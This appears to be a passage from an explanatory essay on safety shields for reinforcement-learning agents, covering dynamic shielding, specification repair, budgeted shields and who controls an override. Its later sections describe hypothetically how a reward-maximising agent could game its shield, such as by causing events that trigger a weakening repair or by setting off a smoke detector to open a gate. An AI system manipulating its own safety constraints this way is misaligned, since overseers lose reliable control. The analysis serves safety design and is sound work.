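Sometimes the probabilities stay the same but the rule changes. A robot in an unfamiliar building, for example, has to avoid each new obstacle it detects. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) compute a shield in advance for each basic rule, such as "stay out of this grid cell". When the robot discovers which rules apply, the system combines their shields.

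The system first keeps only the actions that all the relevant shields allow, but some of these can still lead to a dead end. Suppose a robot that can't turn round is about to enter a corridor, and one rule forbids the left exit while another forbids the right. Entering is safe under either rule alone, but not under both. The system therefore works backwards from such dead ends and removes the actions that lead to them. Corsi and colleagues prove that the resulting shield is as permissive as one computed from scratch for the combined rules, given the same abstraction.

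The robot in their simulations has a square field of view with at least 400 grid cells, so there are at least $2^{400}$ possible combinations of obstacles, far too many to compute a shield for each in advance. Computing one shield per cell took 3 to 19 minutes, depending on cell size. Updating the combined shield then took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds per step, and was up to five times as fast as recomputing it. However, the robot's model uses time steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real robot would have to slow down or stop during the longer updates.

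Changing shields while the robot is moving is also dangerous, because an action that is safe under the current shield might take the robot to a place where the next shield has no safe action. Corsi and colleagues therefore treat everything outside the field of view as an obstacle. If the new shield doesn't cover the robot's position, the old one stays in force until a later shield does. They prove that with these rules the robot always has a safe action, as long as the obstacles don't move. The proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will reach its goal, and in the simulations it sometimes got stuck.

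### Repairing a rule whose assumptions fail

An event that the designer had ruled out may also occur, and the shield may then stop blocking anything, as in the water tank example. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) add a monitor that detects the event and a procedure that repairs the rule.

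One example is a pump in a mine. It must run when the water is high and stay off when methane is present, because running it then could cause an explosion. The designer has assumed that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both requirements.

The repair first weakens the assumption to fit what has happened. It weakens the requirements too only if no shield exists under the weaker assumption. For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping only when there is no methane.

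The rule also includes the goal that high water must always clear eventually. The shield doesn't make the agent pursue this goal, but it blocks any action that would put the goal permanently out of reach. When Georgescu and colleagues first added the goal, no shield existed, because methane could stay in the mine forever. They had to assume that the methane repeatedly clears for at least two steps at a time. The failed computation revealed an assumption that nobody had written down.

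A proof shows that the repaired rule is consistent with what has happened and that the agent can follow it from its present state. The new requirements are never stronger than the old ones, though, so the proof guarantees that some rule remains in force, but not that it still prevents flooding.

In the mine, agents with the repairing shield followed the repaired rule in every test across ten training runs. Agents with fixed shields failed. Agents trained with two constrained learning methods had followed the rule perfectly in training, but succeeded in only about 1 per cent of tests. These figures measure success against the weaker, repaired rule, though no agent could have followed the original one.

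In the video game *Seaquest*, once the submarine's oxygen fell to a certain level, it ran out twice as fast as the designer had assumed. The repair kept the requirement that oxygen never run out, but dropped the obligation to reach divers at some depths. Agents with the repairing shield earned an average reward of 59, compared with 76 for agents whose shield had the correct oxygen model from the start. With only five runs each, this difference could be due to chance. The two constrained learning methods were just as safe but earned only 20 and 22.

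The system pauses the agent while it repairs the rule and computes the new shield. A video game can be paused too, but the water in a mine keeps rising while the agent is stopped.

### Spending a fixed budget

*ProSh* (2025) gives the agent a violation budget, like some of the shields described earlier, but needs no model of the environment. A learned critic estimates the future violations from each action, and the shield adjusts the policy's probabilities so that the expected violations stay within the remaining budget.

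The agent can decide where to use its budget but can't increase it. The remaining guarantee is a limit on the expected cost, which depends on the critic's accuracy. If the critic underestimates a danger, the agent can exceed its budget without any sign of it.

| Shield | What may change | What stays fixed | What remains guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimated from data | Probabilities, and so the permitted actions | Possible transitions, safety rule, risk limit | With one estimator, ranges that probably contain the true values; nothing for random exploration |
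| Switching between rules | Which rules on the list apply | The list and the model of the robot | A safe action is always available if obstacles stand still |
| Repaired | Assumptions and, if necessary, requirements | The conditions a rule can mention and the repair procedure | The agent can keep the repaired rule, which may be weaker |
| Budgeted | Remaining allowance and cost estimates | The total budget | A limit on expected cost that depends on the critic's accuracy |

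### Who controls the gate

An override that never yields keeps the robot in a burning storeroom. The obvious remedy is to let the agent open the gate when it has a good reason, but an agent that maximises reward counts more reward as a good reason. Suppose it can open the gate by paying a price $k$. A forbidden action earns $r$ and does harm with probability $p$, for which the agent loses $H$. The agent will open the gate whenever

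$$r>k+p\,H$$

If turning down the override takes 50 off an agent's reward, and the forbidden action carries a 1 per cent risk of losing 1,000, the agent will take any forbidden action worth more than 60. The override has become a learned penalty with a fixed amount added, and the designer again has to find a number that no reward will exceed.

None of the four engineered shields gives the learner a direct control of this kind, but some of them leave it an indirect influence.

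| Override | What moves the gate | How the learner can influence it |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting pain in a hungry mouse | The body's need for food or water | By eating and drinking, or going without |
| Escape from a shadow | Harmless encounters with shadows | By learning from them, which is the purpose of the gate |
| Fear system with a flexible weight | Recent prediction errors | By keeping to predictable situations, including harmful ones |
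| Shield re-estimated from data | Outcomes that the agent observes | By visiting rewarding states more often |
| Shield that switches between rules | Obstacles that the sensors detect | By moving, which changes what is in view |
| Repaired shield | Events that contradict an assumption | By causing such an event |
| Budgeted shield | The risk taken so far | By choosing where to spend the budget |
| F-16 ground avoidance | The pilot's switch | Not applicable |

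The agent in the fear model has some influence over the weight $\omega$, but it won't learn to manipulate that weight for reward. Its Q-learner values each action as if the agent would always make the best choice afterwards, so its estimates give no credit for lowering $\omega$. With a learning algorithm whose estimates reflect how fear will affect later choices, an agent might come to prefer situations in which its fear is weak.

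The repaired shield is more vulnerable to exploitation by the agent, because repairs can only weaken its requirements. If running the pump reduced the agent's reward and the agent could release methane, it could trigger a repair that removes the requirement to pump. In the mine example, the environment alone determines when methane appears, so the agent can't do this. A designer who uses this method elsewhere would have to check whether the agent can cause any of the events that the rule assumes won't happen, and would also need a way to restore the original rule once conditions return to normal.

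For the storeroom robot, the designer could connect the shield to a smoke detector and let the robot cross the corridor while the alarm sounds. But the robot receives a reward of 10 for each delivery, so if it can set off the detector by stirring up dust, it may learn to do so as a way to leave. Mounting the detector out of reach would help. Giving no reward for deliveries during an alarm would also help, since a false alarm would then bring no reward. In a real fire, the robot could still cross, because the detector responds to smoke regardless of the robot's reward.

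Putting a person in control of the override avoids this incentive, but people also turn overrides off for convenience, so the F-16's system had to be one that pilots would leave switched on. The person's decision also has to last, whereas MCAS could start again seconds after the Lion Air pilots had stopped it.
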